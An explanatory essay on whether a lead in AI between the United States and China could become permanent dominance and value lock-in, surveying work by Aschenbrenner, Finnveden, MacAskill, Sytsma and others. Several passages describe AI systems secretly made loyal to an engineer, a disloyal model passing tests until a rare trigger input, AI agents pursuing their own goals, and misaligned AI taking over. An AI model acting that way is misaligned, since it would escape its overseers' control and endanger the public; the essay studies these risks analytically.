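# Lock-in, permanent values and great-power competition over transformative AI

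## The argument that losing the AI race would be permanent

The United States and China are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence and use it in their economies and armed forces. States that came second in earlier technology races usually suffered for it but survived. Some analysts, company heads and officials think AI will be different. In their view, the first state to build a sufficiently advanced system could gain power that no rival could ever undo, and could then make its own values or form of government permanent. A government that believes this has a strong reason to race, even if it considers the technology dangerous.

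As of December 2026, only the United States and China are serious contenders to build the most advanced systems. Segal calls the AI world bipolar in *The AI Balance of Power*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. American companies, above all Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, make the most capable models. The United States also has more private capital and the best chips, which its companies design and allied firms help to manufacture. China has capable laboratories too, including DeepSeek and Moonshot. Anthropic competes with those laboratories and wants tighter controls on chip sales to them, but its policy paper *2028* (2026) still lists world-class talent, cheap energy and plentiful data among China's strengths. Segal also counts it as a strength that the Communist Party sets the strategy and steers Chinese firms towards it, whereas the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out in late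 2025 and early 2026 over surveillance and autonomous weapons. The European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea hope for an edge in some part of the supply chain, such as chips or data centres, or in spreading AI through their own economies.

### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does almost all cognitive work at least as well as capable humans. Definitions vary a little, and *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines it as AI that at least matches the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at practically every cognitive task. Transformative AI, a looser term, is AI that changes economies and military power at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

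An intelligence explosion is very fast AI progress that happens when AI systems do the research that improves AI. Better systems do better research, which produces better systems, and this loop may include chip design and manufacturing as well as software. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think the early stages of an intelligence explosion are arguably already visible, given how much AI engineering now depends on AI coding agents.

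The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* for a lead, in technology and otherwise, large enough to let its holder achieve "complete world domination". Under this definition, a state could have such an advantage and decline to use it, and that choice greatly affects whether the advantage lasts.

Lock-in is an event after which some important feature of the long-run future is much less uncertain and very hard to change. *What is lock-in?*, a survey on the forum LessWrong, defines it more formally, saying that a feature is locked in if it stays constant, within some margin of error, from one time to a far later one. This definition includes harmless features, such as the Great Wall of China. The worry about AI is value lock-in, in which the values of those who hold power become so fixed that values outside a narrow range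 are very unlikely ever to prevail.

A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make other states less safe, so they respond in kind. This can happen even if neither side wants a conflict. Rendall and colleagues warn that the mere possibility of someone using superintelligence to take over the world could set off an intense security dilemma.

### Five links

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, put nearly the whole argument into a single text in June 2024, *Situational Awareness'* chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*. It has five links:

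1. One state gets ahead of all others in advanced AI.
2. Its lead becomes dominance over its rivals.
3. The dominance becomes permanent.
4. The winner's values or regime then prevail indefinitely.
5. Coming second is therefore intolerable, and racing is rational even at high risk.

Someone leads in every technology, so the argument has to start by claiming that the leader's advantage will grow. Proponents expect an intelligence explosion to make it grow. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs their reasoning: once AI systems do the research, the pace of progress depends on how good those systems are, so whoever has the best ones pulls ahead at an increasing rate. Aschenbrenner thought that if the explosion were rapid, a lead of only months could be decisive. But followers can copy the leader's work. Aschenbrenner expected China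 to steal the key algorithms or a finished model unless American laboratories greatly improved their security. The writer Dan Wang, quoted in Sam Roggeveen's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* for the Lowy Institute, expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely behind any American superintelligence even without theft.

Aschenbrenner used the 1991 Gulf War to argue that a technological lead can bring military dominance. A coalition with a lead of perhaps 20 to 30 years destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war, with 292 coalition deaths. If superintelligence compressed decades of military research into a few years, a short lead in AI could give as large an advantage. Aschenbrenner thought this would probably be enough even against nuclear weapons, because better sensors could find submarines and robot factories could produce thousands of missile interceptors.

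But Iraq had no nuclear weapons. The political scientist James Fearon, whose work Rendall and colleagues discuss, argues that countermeasures could defeat attempts to disarm a nuclear power, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. New weapons also have to be procured and produced. And a state can be far stronger than its opponent and still not get its way. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, which Mateusz wrote at the research group Convergence Analysis, gives the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq as examples. Iraq therefore supports both sides of the debate, because it shows that a technological lead can win a battle completely and still settle little afterwards.

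A lead becomes permanent only if the leader stops everyone else from catching up. Amadori and colleagues describe a dominant state doing this by forcing all other AI programmes to close, through threats or attacks. *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, an essay on the website of the pseudonymous writer Gwern, challenges advocates of racing to explain the value of reaching AGI a year or two before China and then standing by while China catches up. Aschenbrenner, one such advocate, proposed that once the United States was clearly going to win, it should offer its adversaries non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for a ban on their own programmes. That is gentler than an attack, but the leader must still be willing to enforce the ban for as long as its dominance is to last.

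A state could also dominate the world without settling what the world will value, or even how the state itself will be run. Aschenbrenner observed that past dictatorships were never permanent, but a ruler with perfectly obedient robot police and soldiers would have little to fear from coups or uprisings. Such forces would also endanger the winner's own constitution. Amadori and colleagues describe "snap coups", in which an engineer or an intruder could plant a hidden means of control in the system, and whoever holds it could overthrow the government that won the race. A democracy has the most to lose from this. It might also not want its present values fixed forever; Aschenbrenner said he preferred democracy because it leaves room to correct mistakes.

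This argument does not by itself justify a policy of racing. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* describes the resulting situation as a "suicide region", in which Washington and Beijing both understand that the technology is unsafe, but each fears the other getting it first even more. That fear justifies racing only if the rival is also racing, or would race whatever the other side did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count this among the four assumptions that the case for racing depends on. Rendall and colleagues judged in October 2026 that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, an American crash programme might cause China to start racing.

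Mateusz makes a related complaint that people argue over whether racing is America's best bet once other countries have reacted. In doing so, they take for granted three earlier claims that each need their own defence: that AI capable of giving a country world domination is possible, that American domination would be good, and that the United States could achieve it soon enough to justify the investment.

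The argument fails if any one of its links fails, so the doubts multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the first four links has a 70 per cent chance of holding if the ones before it do. The chance that all four hold is then about 24 per cent. A believer can fairly reply that a one-in-four chance of permanent subjection is still intolerable. But the same reasoning counts equally against racing, because losing control of a superintelligent system would also be permanent, and a hurried programme makes that more likely. Aschenbrenner's answer was that a comfortable lead would leave time for safety work, which a neck-and-neck race would not. This is a reason to want a large lead, though trying for one may push the rival to run its own programme at full speed.

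### Valuable, decisive, irreversible

People who speak of winning the AI race may mean that leadership in AI is valuable, decisive or irreversible, and they often switch between these meanings. Paul Triolo, in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, describes a narrative among American policymakers and think tanks in which whoever reaches something like AGI wins. The Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* sums up the dominant view in Washington's AI policy circles as a belief in a "durable, possibly permanent lead", which leaves open the important question of whether the lead could be reversed.

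A lead in stealth aircraft is valuable, but, as Aschenbrenner granted, a country can fall behind in one or two such technologies and make up for it elsewhere. A government should spend up to what such a lead is worth, and it would be foolish to risk catastrophe for it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to call this kind of competition a race. They point out that there is no GDP race, because GDP has no finish line and a country the leader cannot dominate may eventually catch up.

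Someone can hold this view and still push hard for an advantage. Anthropic wants the United States to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months, yet warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line after which one side has conclusively won. It uses "lock in" in the everyday sense, and a lead of that length falls far short of lock-in as defined above.

Roggeveen writes that the Second World War would surely have turned out differently if Nazi Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built the atomic bomb first, and that for a country fighting that war, almost any sacrifice to be first was justified. The American monopoly nevertheless ended in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. It is much less clear that coming second, or even fourth, made so much difference in the Cold War that followed. A decisive but temporary lead therefore justifies an all-out race when a state expects its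 rival to use that lead to conquer or disarm it before it can catch up. The case for racing is weaker between states that expect to go on living with each other.

No country has ever held an irreversible lead of this kind, so the example has to be hypothetical. A government reaches superintelligence first, shuts down every other AI programme on Earth, and enforces the ban with machines that do not tire or change sides. Its rivals have no chance to catch up as the Soviet Union did in 1949, when it tested its first atomic bomb. If losing means this, even a state at peace has reason to accept almost any harm to win the race, because it could never recover from losing. The exception is harm that is itself permanent, such as human extinction.

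### Who expects what

Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion about AI into three doctrines. The argument that losing the race would be permanent belongs to the dominance doctrine. Its adherents expect that superintelligence will arrive soon, that whoever builds it first will gain overwhelming power over everyone else, and that its operators will be able to keep it under control.

Adherents of what the paper calls the extinction doctrine accept the argument's claims about speed and power but disagree about control. They think humanity is not on course to solve the alignment problem, the technical problem of making AI act as its operators intend, before it builds systems too capable to restrain. They can therefore accept that the outcome would be irreversible while denying that any state would win. Rendall and colleagues make the same point in terms of international relations, arguing that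 superintelligence might let one state put itself at the top of a world hierarchy or might take that place itself.

Adherents of the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over much or nearly all of the work that humans now do, but they expect the system of sovereign states to survive. They think AI leadership is valuable, perhaps enormously so, but would not let one country rule the rest. Many of them expect slow progress. Estimates of when AGI will arrive have shortened sharply in recent years, but the doctrine can hold even if AGI arrives soon. Wang denies being a sceptic about AI and doubts only that it would give a country a decisive strategic advantage, because an American monopoly on superintelligence might not last any longer than the American monopoly on the atomic bomb did.

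This makes the replacement category very broad. It includes people who see AI as one more wave of automation and people who expect an upheaval on the scale of the nuclear age but no permanent victor, and the two groups would give a government quite different advice. Individuals are also hard to classify. The paper cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, under all three headings: for the hope that democracies might turn a temporary lead into a durable one, for a 10 to 25 per cent estimate of civilisational catastrophe, and for an essay in which AI transforms medicine and work while the political order stays recognisable.

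## How advanced AI could make values or a regime permanent

Emperors and dictators have often wanted to keep their societies unchanged forever, but none has succeeded. In *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), Holden Karnofsky asks what stopped them and which of those obstacles advanced technology would remove. Aschenbrenner's hypothetical ruler, whose robot soldiers obey perfectly, would escape only some of the dangers that ended earlier regimes.

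### Why regimes and values have changed until now

Rulers die, and their successors may want something else. The economist Bryan Caplan called succession the key to the longevity of totalitarian states in *what the future*, a 2005 Econlib post. Such a state can keep its future leaders loyal by shielding them from the outside world, but then it falls dangerously behind its rivals. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) cites Caplan's later judgement that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But it also cites an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which indicates that without ageing, the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. Democracies change too, as new generations of voters replace old ones.

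A living ruler still has to work through other people. Officials and soldiers care about their own survival and status, so they carry out orders imperfectly and sometimes turn on whoever gives them. Some coups and revolutions succeed because the army or the security forces join in or stand aside, and others even though the regime's supporters fight for it.

New technology can shift values without anyone planning it. Farming brought people together in larger groups, which favoured hierarchy over equality, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Foreigners can end a regime by defeating it in war. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years before Germany lost the Second World War, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies conquered it. Foreigners can also unsettle a regime without invading. Japan had almost given up guns until an American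 fleet arrived in 1853, and Caplan thinks Soviet party members lost faith in their system because people abroad were obviously richer and happier.

AI could weaken most of these causes. Software does not age, and if AI systems did the work of officials and soldiers, a regime would depend much less on human supporters. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, warn that leaders could replace their human personnel with systems loyal only to them, which would make a coup easier to stage. Replacing them would also make the resulting regime harder to overthrow. Inventions would stop disrupting society once nothing major remained to invent, a hypothetical point Bostrom calls technological maturity. AI might not reduce the threat from foreign rivals, because they may have advanced AI as well.

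### Storing values and acting on them

Finnveden and colleagues assume that AGI exists and can do every task at least as cheaply as any particular human. They define global value lock-in as value lock-in that covers every powerful actor in a civilisation. Before some moment, those actors might adopt many different values, and afterwards they are very unlikely to leave a much smaller set. The lock-in can last until the civilisation ends, or for a shorter time if that is at least millions of years and substantially affects how good the future is. Change has to be very unlikely but not impossible, so the definition includes a ruler who could allow free elections tomorrow but almost certainly never will.

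One argument that AGI could make values permanent begins with how values are preserved. Writing preserves them badly, because nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would have thought about a dilemma that modern technology created. A regime with AGI could preserve a whole mind instead. This might be an emulation (a working digital copy of a person's brain) or an AI system that had spent a long time discussing with the founders how their principles apply to difficult cases. Later generations could then ask it new questions.

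Computers occasionally corrupt the data they hold. The simplest remedy is to keep several copies of each bit and use the majority value. Suppose each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong and the errors are independent. With three copies, the majority is wrong about three times in a trillion. With five, it is wrong about once in a hundred million billion. The same method protects calculations if several machines perform each step and pass on the most common answer. A calculation of *w* steps then takes work proportional to *w* log *w*, so the extra work per step for a trillion steps is only twice that for a million.

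A meteor or an earthquake could damage every copy in a building at once, so the regime would also keep full copies in distant places. Suppose each of five sites has a one-in-a-thousand chance of destruction on any given day, and the regime replaces a lost copy within a day. The chance of losing all five at once in a billion years is about 0.04 per cent. Only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack would then be a serious threat.

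Stored values have no effect unless someone acts on them. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that a regime could secure permanent loyalty far more easily from AI supporters than from human ones. But the alignment problem is still unsolved. Finnveden and colleagues accept this but argue that a regime seeking lock-in would face a simpler version of the problem. Human-level systems would be enough, so the regime would not have to align AI much more intelligent than the AI's overseers. If the regime was already dominant, it could ban rival AI and then use methods too slow and expensive for anyone with competitors. Small errors might also be tolerable, since founders could prefer an AI that mostly shared their values to an endless line of human successors.

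A state in the middle of a race does not have this slack, and it may be building systems well beyond human level before it understands the ones it has. Finnveden and colleagues add that if alignment fails, misaligned AI systems would probably rule the world, so politics would not continue as usual.

Goldstein and Salib (2026) raise a political version of the same doubt in *Liberalism Forever*. They argue that AI agents may have their own goals, which would bring them into the same conflicts with leaders that human subjects have. The agents might, for example, demand a share of the wealth. A dictator who replaced the army with such agents would still depend on unreliable supporters.

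### Keeping values from drifting

Error correction keeps data intact and makes programs run correctly, but it cannot stop a correctly running system's goals from changing. An AI that governs has to keep learning, and learning could shift its goals if they are intertwined with the rest of its thinking, as human values seem to be. Finnveden and colleagues describe several ways for an institution to prevent this.

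A regime could frequently reset its AI systems to a state it has thoroughly tested. For jobs that need long experience, it could have less experienced copies supervise. For instance, an AI engineer might spend a long time on a problem, while copies that had thought about it much less would have to approve every new design.

For a new or especially important decision, the institution could start an unaltered copy of the original system and explain the situation to it. The philosopher William MacAskill, in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research group Forethought, compares this to conjuring the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution. How the advisers present the facts could sway the verdict, so the institution would start several copies, give them different summaries with the arguments in different orders, and have them compare conclusions.

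A majority vote among many systems with slightly different backgrounds would cancel out random drift, but it would not help if the same argument changed every copy's values in the same direction. As a last resort, the institution could keep its systems away from such arguments. It could halt progress in philosophy, or even all technological progress, so that new dilemmas never came up.

Testing could also miss a disloyal system that behaves well until it receives an input that is easy to recognise but practically impossible for testers to produce, such as the factors of a certain enormous number. To catch it, the institution would need tools that reveal the system's internal reasoning. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution willing to spend heavily on such tools could eventually develop AI transparent enough for them to work.

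The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the durability of software would make values or a regime permanent. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Hanson, 2022) points out that firms, cities and nations are roughly immortal and yet often change their values greatly. Software can last forever too, but its values often change and it "consistently rots". *Will World Government Rot?* attributes this rot to programmers, who keep adding features and adapting a program to new hardware and customers until its parts depend on one another so heavily that further changes become too expensive. Legal codes harden in a similar way, and older firms grow more slowly. A world government, with no competitor to replace it, might decay too.

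An institution that froze its surroundings would avoid much of this because it would have little to adapt to, while one that kept inventing and expanding would be more exposed. Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident about stability lasting millions of years on Earth, partly because it is compatible with complete stagnation. But a stagnant state is safe only if it has no serious rivals.

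Hanson has also partly come round to the worry. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he admits that he had missed the most worrying case, a competent world government with bad values. Such a government might use betting markets to choose the policies that would best serve some sacred long-term goal. If that goal required civilisation to survive, the markets might be enough to prevent a collapse.

Values might also converge instead of drifting apart. If there are moral truths that any careful thinker eventually finds, then every institution that takes philosophy seriously could end up behaving in much the same way, whatever values it started with. Finnveden and colleagues concede that their claim would then hold only for institutions that refused to look into certain questions. Goldstein and Salib argue that a group that shuts out unwelcome arguments also loses trade, allies and converts, and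 may die out. That is a good argument about groups that have to compete, but a regime with no competitors could keep refusing indefinitely.

### Holding off challengers

The last step of the argument in *AGI and Lock-in* concerns a "dominant institution" that has uncontested military and economic dominance, can produce any number of reliably aligned AI agents, and tries to keep its power for as long as possible. A strike would not hurt it, because its agents would do all the essential work. It could also watch everyone, because its agents would far outnumber any humans or disloyal machines.

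As an extreme case, Finnveden and colleagues imagine a separate human-level AI watching each person constantly. In 2022, renting eight advanced AI chips cost about $10 an hour, and together they probably had at least as much processing power as a human brain. At that price, watching 8 billion people around the clock would have cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times the output of the world economy. If the price fell a thousandfold, the cost would be less than 1 per cent of that output. Computing has become between 6 and 300 times cheaper each decade, and at that rate a thousandfold fall would take between 12 and 39 years. Current chips are approaching physical limits, which could slow the fall, but AGI might speed it up.

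The institution would probably need only to stop others from acquiring weapons of mass destruction, building a rival power or escaping into space to found one. The population might still be able to make changes by voting, if the founders had wanted that. Finnveden and colleagues are most unsure about cybersecurity, because an attack that a decentralised world would withstand might cripple one with a single centre of power.

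They consider their arguments about storage and suppressing challengers solid, and those about alignment and drift somewhat less certain. Leaving aside contact with aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years. But these claims are about what is feasible, and they say little about how likely it is to happen. They write that perhaps almost nobody would choose to build an institution whose goals they could not later change.

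### Lock-in without world rule or a plan

MacAskill addresses how likely lock-in is, and describes ways for values to persist that depend less on one institution suppressing everyone else. One is immortality. Suppose that in the 1950s Stalin had uploaded his mind to a computer, or trained an AI to imitate him closely, and filled the Politburo, police and army with copies. MacAskill thinks the regime could have lasted indefinitely if no outsiders had interfered. Finnveden and colleagues give a reason to doubt this example. Human goals are partly selfish, so copies of one person could come into conflict as each pursued its own happiness.

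Rulers could also design the generations that follow them. If most new minds are AI systems, their makers will choose what those systems want. Parents may also one day be able to choose their children's preferences. A dictatorship might then need no secret police, because its rulers would have designed the population to approve of it. The same power could make a free society's moral views permanent. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. Moral progress may work the same way. If so, a generation that designs the next one could stop it.

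People might even make their own beliefs and loyalties permanent. A religious believer could choose to become permanently certain of their faith, whatever evidence they later saw. A party member could prove their loyalty by making it irrevocable. MacAskill thinks social pressure might also push ordinary people to make themselves unable to entertain views that their community finds abhorrent.

None of these methods requires a world government. A single country could train an AGI to understand its constitution, put its police and military robots under the AGI's authority, and keep copies of the original to check for drift. The lock-in would last if the country later dominated the world or kept its share of global power. It could keep its share if defence became much easier than attack and stayed that way. In the past, castles and trenches favoured defenders only until attackers found ways to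 overcome them. MacAskill suggests that the distances between stars might favour defenders permanently, so whoever settled a star system first could keep it.

A regime could also achieve permanent control in stages, which MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". A world government that is secure for 10 years could use that time to secure the next 20, then use those to secure the next 40, and so on. Its chance of lasting forever depends on how fast its risk of losing power falls. If the risk stays at 10 per cent in each period, the regime has only a 35 per cent chance of surviving the first ten periods, which total just over 10,000 years. If the risk starts at 10 per cent and halves each period, the regime has about an 81 per cent chance of lasting forever.

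Lock-in could happen without anyone intending it. MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, notes that the world might agree on a few minimal norms that gradually harden into much more restrictive ones. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) gives a mathematical model of one way this might happen. Institutions influence users, users influence AI systems, and those systems influence the institutions. In the model, this loop can settle on a consensus that is worse for most or even all of the groups involved. It is still unclear how strong the effect would be in a real society.

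MacAskill also estimates that the variance in the value of the future, meaning how widely the possible futures differ in how good they are, will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. This is a personal judgement, not a result derived from a model. Although he takes lock-in very seriously, he still expects about two-thirds of the variance to remain.

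### Competition between states

Karnofsky lists lock-in as a weak point in his argument that this could be the most important century in history. Technology could remove death, internal disorder and natural disasters as sources of change. It would not obviously remove war, because governments with advanced AI could still attack one another. He thinks military competition might still end if the first developer quickly gained the equivalent of several centuries' lead in technology, if the great powers agreed to divide up space, or if settlements there were too hard to attack. But he is "far from confident in the thinking here".

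Even if competition continues, the future might be predictable. Karnofsky describes a galaxy full of digital beings that do little except work and fight for resources, because the ones that did anything else were outcompeted. A state's values could disappear through this kind of competition even if it won the AI race.

Goldstein and Salib argue that lock-in is mainly a question about institutions and only secondarily about technology, because no state or other body in history has been a dominant institution as *AGI and Lock-in* defines one. Elections, separated powers and individual rights exist to prevent that kind of dominance, and Goldstein and Salib see no reason why people in a democracy would agree to give up these protections. Finnveden and colleagues partly answer this by pointing out that a world government has been technologically possible for only a short time, so its absence so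 far is weak evidence about the future. Goldstein and Salib's argument is also mostly about consent, so it does less to rule out a state that dominates others without their agreement.

Attempts to end the race could remove competition. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the great powers might agree to stronger global governance to stop countries from racing, and that a global government's constitution could then last for an extremely long time. AI-enforced treaties between separate states could also be very durable. Hanson thinks central bodies with the power to limit competition are more dangerous than the competition itself, and Caplan warned in 2005 that any movement towards world government was the great political danger.

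### What a state would need first

A state with the best AI could make its values permanent only if that AI could do every job the state's survival depends on, from policing and fighting to generating power and building more machines. Until then, the people who do those jobs keep some power over the state. The state would also have to align its AI systems, check that they stayed aligned, and make sure that no engineer had secretly made them loyal to someone else. To protect itself from outsiders, it would have to dominate them or build defences they could not break. Its leaders would have to want permanence, agree on what to make permanent, and stay in power long enough to achieve it.

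Finnveden and colleagues argue that human-level AI, without superintelligence, is enough to make a regime permanent. If so, a country that reached AGI two years after its rival could still lock in its own regime at home, unless the rival had used those two years to disarm or dominate it. A government that mainly fears losing its own system therefore has to judge whether the leading country could disarm or dominate it in the time available.

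## Whether a lead in AI becomes lasting dominance

The leading country might dominate its rivals through research, if its AI improves so fast that nobody can catch up. It might also dominate them by outgrowing every other economy, or by building weapons that overcome even a nuclear arsenal.

### What a lead in time is worth

Analysts usually state a lead in AI in months. If a measure of capability doubles every *T* months, a country that is *L* months ahead leads by a factor of 2^(*L*/*T*). One such measure is a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, measures time horizons on mostly software tasks. On those tasks, time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, a 3-month lead is a factor of about 1.8, a 12-month lead about 10, and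 a 24-month lead about 100.

A country whose models can finish 100-hour tasks is not a hundred times as powerful as one whose models stop at one hour, because the factor of 100 is only a ratio of task lengths. The shorter horizon is already enough for much work, though a small difference could matter enormously in some cases, for instance if only the better model could find the flaw in an enemy's network. Power also depends on things that grow far more slowly than time horizons. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) estimates that factories and machines would double about once a year soon after AGI, though a faster pace is possible. At one doubling a year, a three-month lead means only 19 per cent more factories.

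The formula also shows that a lead does not grow by itself. If both countries' time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, a country that is 12 months ahead will have time horizons ten times as long as its rival's, both this year and next. The ratio rises only if progress accelerates. Some acceleration has already happened. Before 2024, time horizons grew about threefold a year, so a country 12 months ahead had time horizons about three times as long.

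An intelligence explosion would accelerate progress much more. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the think tank RAND, uses estimates by Eth and Davidson, who found that advances in AI software were equivalent to doubling computing power about every six months. They think automated research could shorten that to one or two months. Suppose two countries make the same progress, but one is three months behind. While software efficiency doubles every six months, the leader's software is 1.4 times as efficient as its rival's. If the leader then automates its research and its software efficiency starts doubling every month, its software will be eight times as efficient by the time the rival automates too.

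After that the ratio stops rising, because the rival is now doubling every month too. Once the leader runs into diminishing returns, the rival catches up. On these assumptions, an explosion gives the leader unusual but temporary superiority, which becomes lasting only if the leader uses it to do something its rival cannot reverse.

Researchers disagree about how long an intelligence explosion could continue. It keeps going only if each advance speeds up research enough to outweigh the added difficulty of finding the next one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave the question open, citing work by Brundage and Werner, who point out that adding computing power and data brings diminishing returns, which makes the frontier harder to advance than to follow. Better algorithms might avoid these diminishing returns, but they may have limits of their own.

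### How far behind China is

The usual way to estimate China's lag is to compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones. This is a reasonable proxy because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its general capability index. That is similar to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months.

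Other tests show a longer lag. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on LessWrong, puts it at four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see and train for. With one doubling every 3.6 months, lags of three to ten months amount to factors of roughly 2 to 7. All these figures cover only released models. American laboratories also have stronger unreleased models, so the real gap may be wider.

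The gap stays this small partly because followers can learn from the leader. A laboratory can distil a stronger model, which means buying ordinary access to it and training its own model on the answers. Followers can also learn from published methods, and sometimes a hint about a method is enough for them to reproduce it. OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model included a graph showing that the model did better when it used more computing power on each answer. Forethought thinks the announcement alone made similar systems much easier to build. China's DeepSeek then copied and improved on American training techniques for its R1 model. When a laboratory releases its model's weights, every other laboratory can build on them.

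A state could also steal a finished model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level security scale on which only the top level would withstand a priority operation by a well-resourced state. Analysts generally place AI companies at level two or three, and reaching level four or five would take far more than a few months of quick fixes. A state that stole a model would still need enough chips to run it and enough skill to improve it.

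These channels might fail when they matter most. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* points out that leaking and spying happen at a human pace. If the leader were making years of progress in a few months, a model stolen in spring could be badly out of date by autumn. The leader could also stop distillation by keeping its best models to itself, although it would lose the revenue from selling access. The small gap of 2026 is therefore good evidence about competition between companies that sell their best models, but weaker evidence about a secretive government programme during an intelligence explosion.

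### An economic lead that feeds on itself

A lead might also compound through the economy, even without an intelligence explosion. Sytsma uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for an economic lead that reinforces itself until the follower can no longer compete. To find out when this would happen, Sytsma modelled a leading and a following economy in a world where AI can completely replace human labour.

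The model tracks several gaps between them. The technology gap *x* is how much better the leader's AI is, the deployment gap *z* is how much more widely the leader uses it, and the hardware gap *h* is how much more capacity the leader has to run it. There is also a gap in ordinary capital, *k*, such as buildings and machinery. All of these are logarithms, so 0 means the two are equal, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much. Together they determine the gap in income per head:

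*y* = 0.3*k* + 0.7(*x* + *z*)

Three equations describe how the main gaps change from year to year. In slightly simplified notation, they are:

- change in *x* = *φ* + *ax* + *βz*
- change in *z* = *ξ* + *ρx* + *bz* − *τ* max(*z* − *h*, 0)
- change in *h* = *ψ* + *μy* + *ch*

The first term in each equation is a head start, which lasts between 3 and 24 months and then fades. The numbers *a*, *b* and *c* set how fast each gap grows or shrinks on its own. They are negative if the follower catches up by copying and investing. At *a* = −0.14, for example, the technology gap halves about every five years. A positive *a* represents an intelligence explosion, in which the leader's advantage grows faster as its AI improves.

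The remaining terms link the gaps to each other. Companies learn from using AI, so wider deployment improves the technology (*β*), and better technology is worth deploying more widely (*ρ*). A richer country can spend more on hardware (*μ*). If deployment outgrows the available hardware, the shortage holds it back (*τ*), and the leader learns only from the AI it can run.

Once the head start has faded, the result depends on whether the loops widen the gaps faster than catching up closes them. When hardware is plentiful, the gaps shrink to zero if *a* + *b* is negative and *ab* is greater than *βρ*. Suppose *a* and *b* are both −0.2, so each gap alone would shrink by about a fifth every year and *ab* is 0.04. If *β* and *ρ* are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the follower catches up. If both are 0.3, their product is 0.09 and even a tiny lead grows without limit. Sytsma calls this loop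 between use and improvement a flywheel.

Scarce hardware slows the leader, but it can also protect the lead. The leader spends its extra income on chips, which let it use more AI. That experience improves its AI, which raises its income again. In the version of the model where capital adjusts quickly, this loop outweighs rivals' catching up when *βμ* is greater than *a*(*c* + *μ*). Sytsma lets *μ* range from a level that matches current spending, a few tenths of a per cent of GDP a year, to one that matches a wartime mobilisation of 10 per cent.

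Nobody knows the true values of most of these numbers, so Sytsma used a Monte Carlo simulation, running the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. Each run covered 20 years, and the simulation included four lengths of head start, with capital adjusting either quickly or slowly. Across all runs, about 21 per cent ended in convergence. In another 28 per cent, the gap was growing but not extreme, with the leader's income on average only about 30 per cent higher after 20 years. In the other 51 per cent, the leader became at least a hundred times richer than the follower. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed the share of runs that converged.

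These percentages depend on the range of *a* that Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities that a country will come to dominate. He drew *a* evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five-eighths of the runs had a positive *a*, which produces an intelligence explosion, and all of those runs diverge. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had a positive *a* and 82 did not. Those 82 are about one in 18 of the roughly 1,500 runs, out of 4,000, that would have had no explosion.

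The upper limit of 0.50 is largely assumed. Sytsma started from Eth and Davidson's estimate of how much automation would speed up software progress, then assumed that half of that progress matters to the wider economy and that a quarter of the speed-up would remain as a gap after the follower had copied what it could. But people who disagree about dominance are arguing over how much the follower can copy. Sytsma also acknowledges that if catching up became faster as the gap widened, the gap would become very large but would not grow forever.

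The model is more useful for identifying what to watch. Sytsma had no historical precedent for measuring *β*, the amount that companies learn from deployment, and so let it range from 0 to 1. Evidence may soon come from training directly on users' feedback. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) identifies this as an area where closed laboratories could pull ahead of open ones, because they have the users. If they do, a flywheel like the one in the model would be operating.

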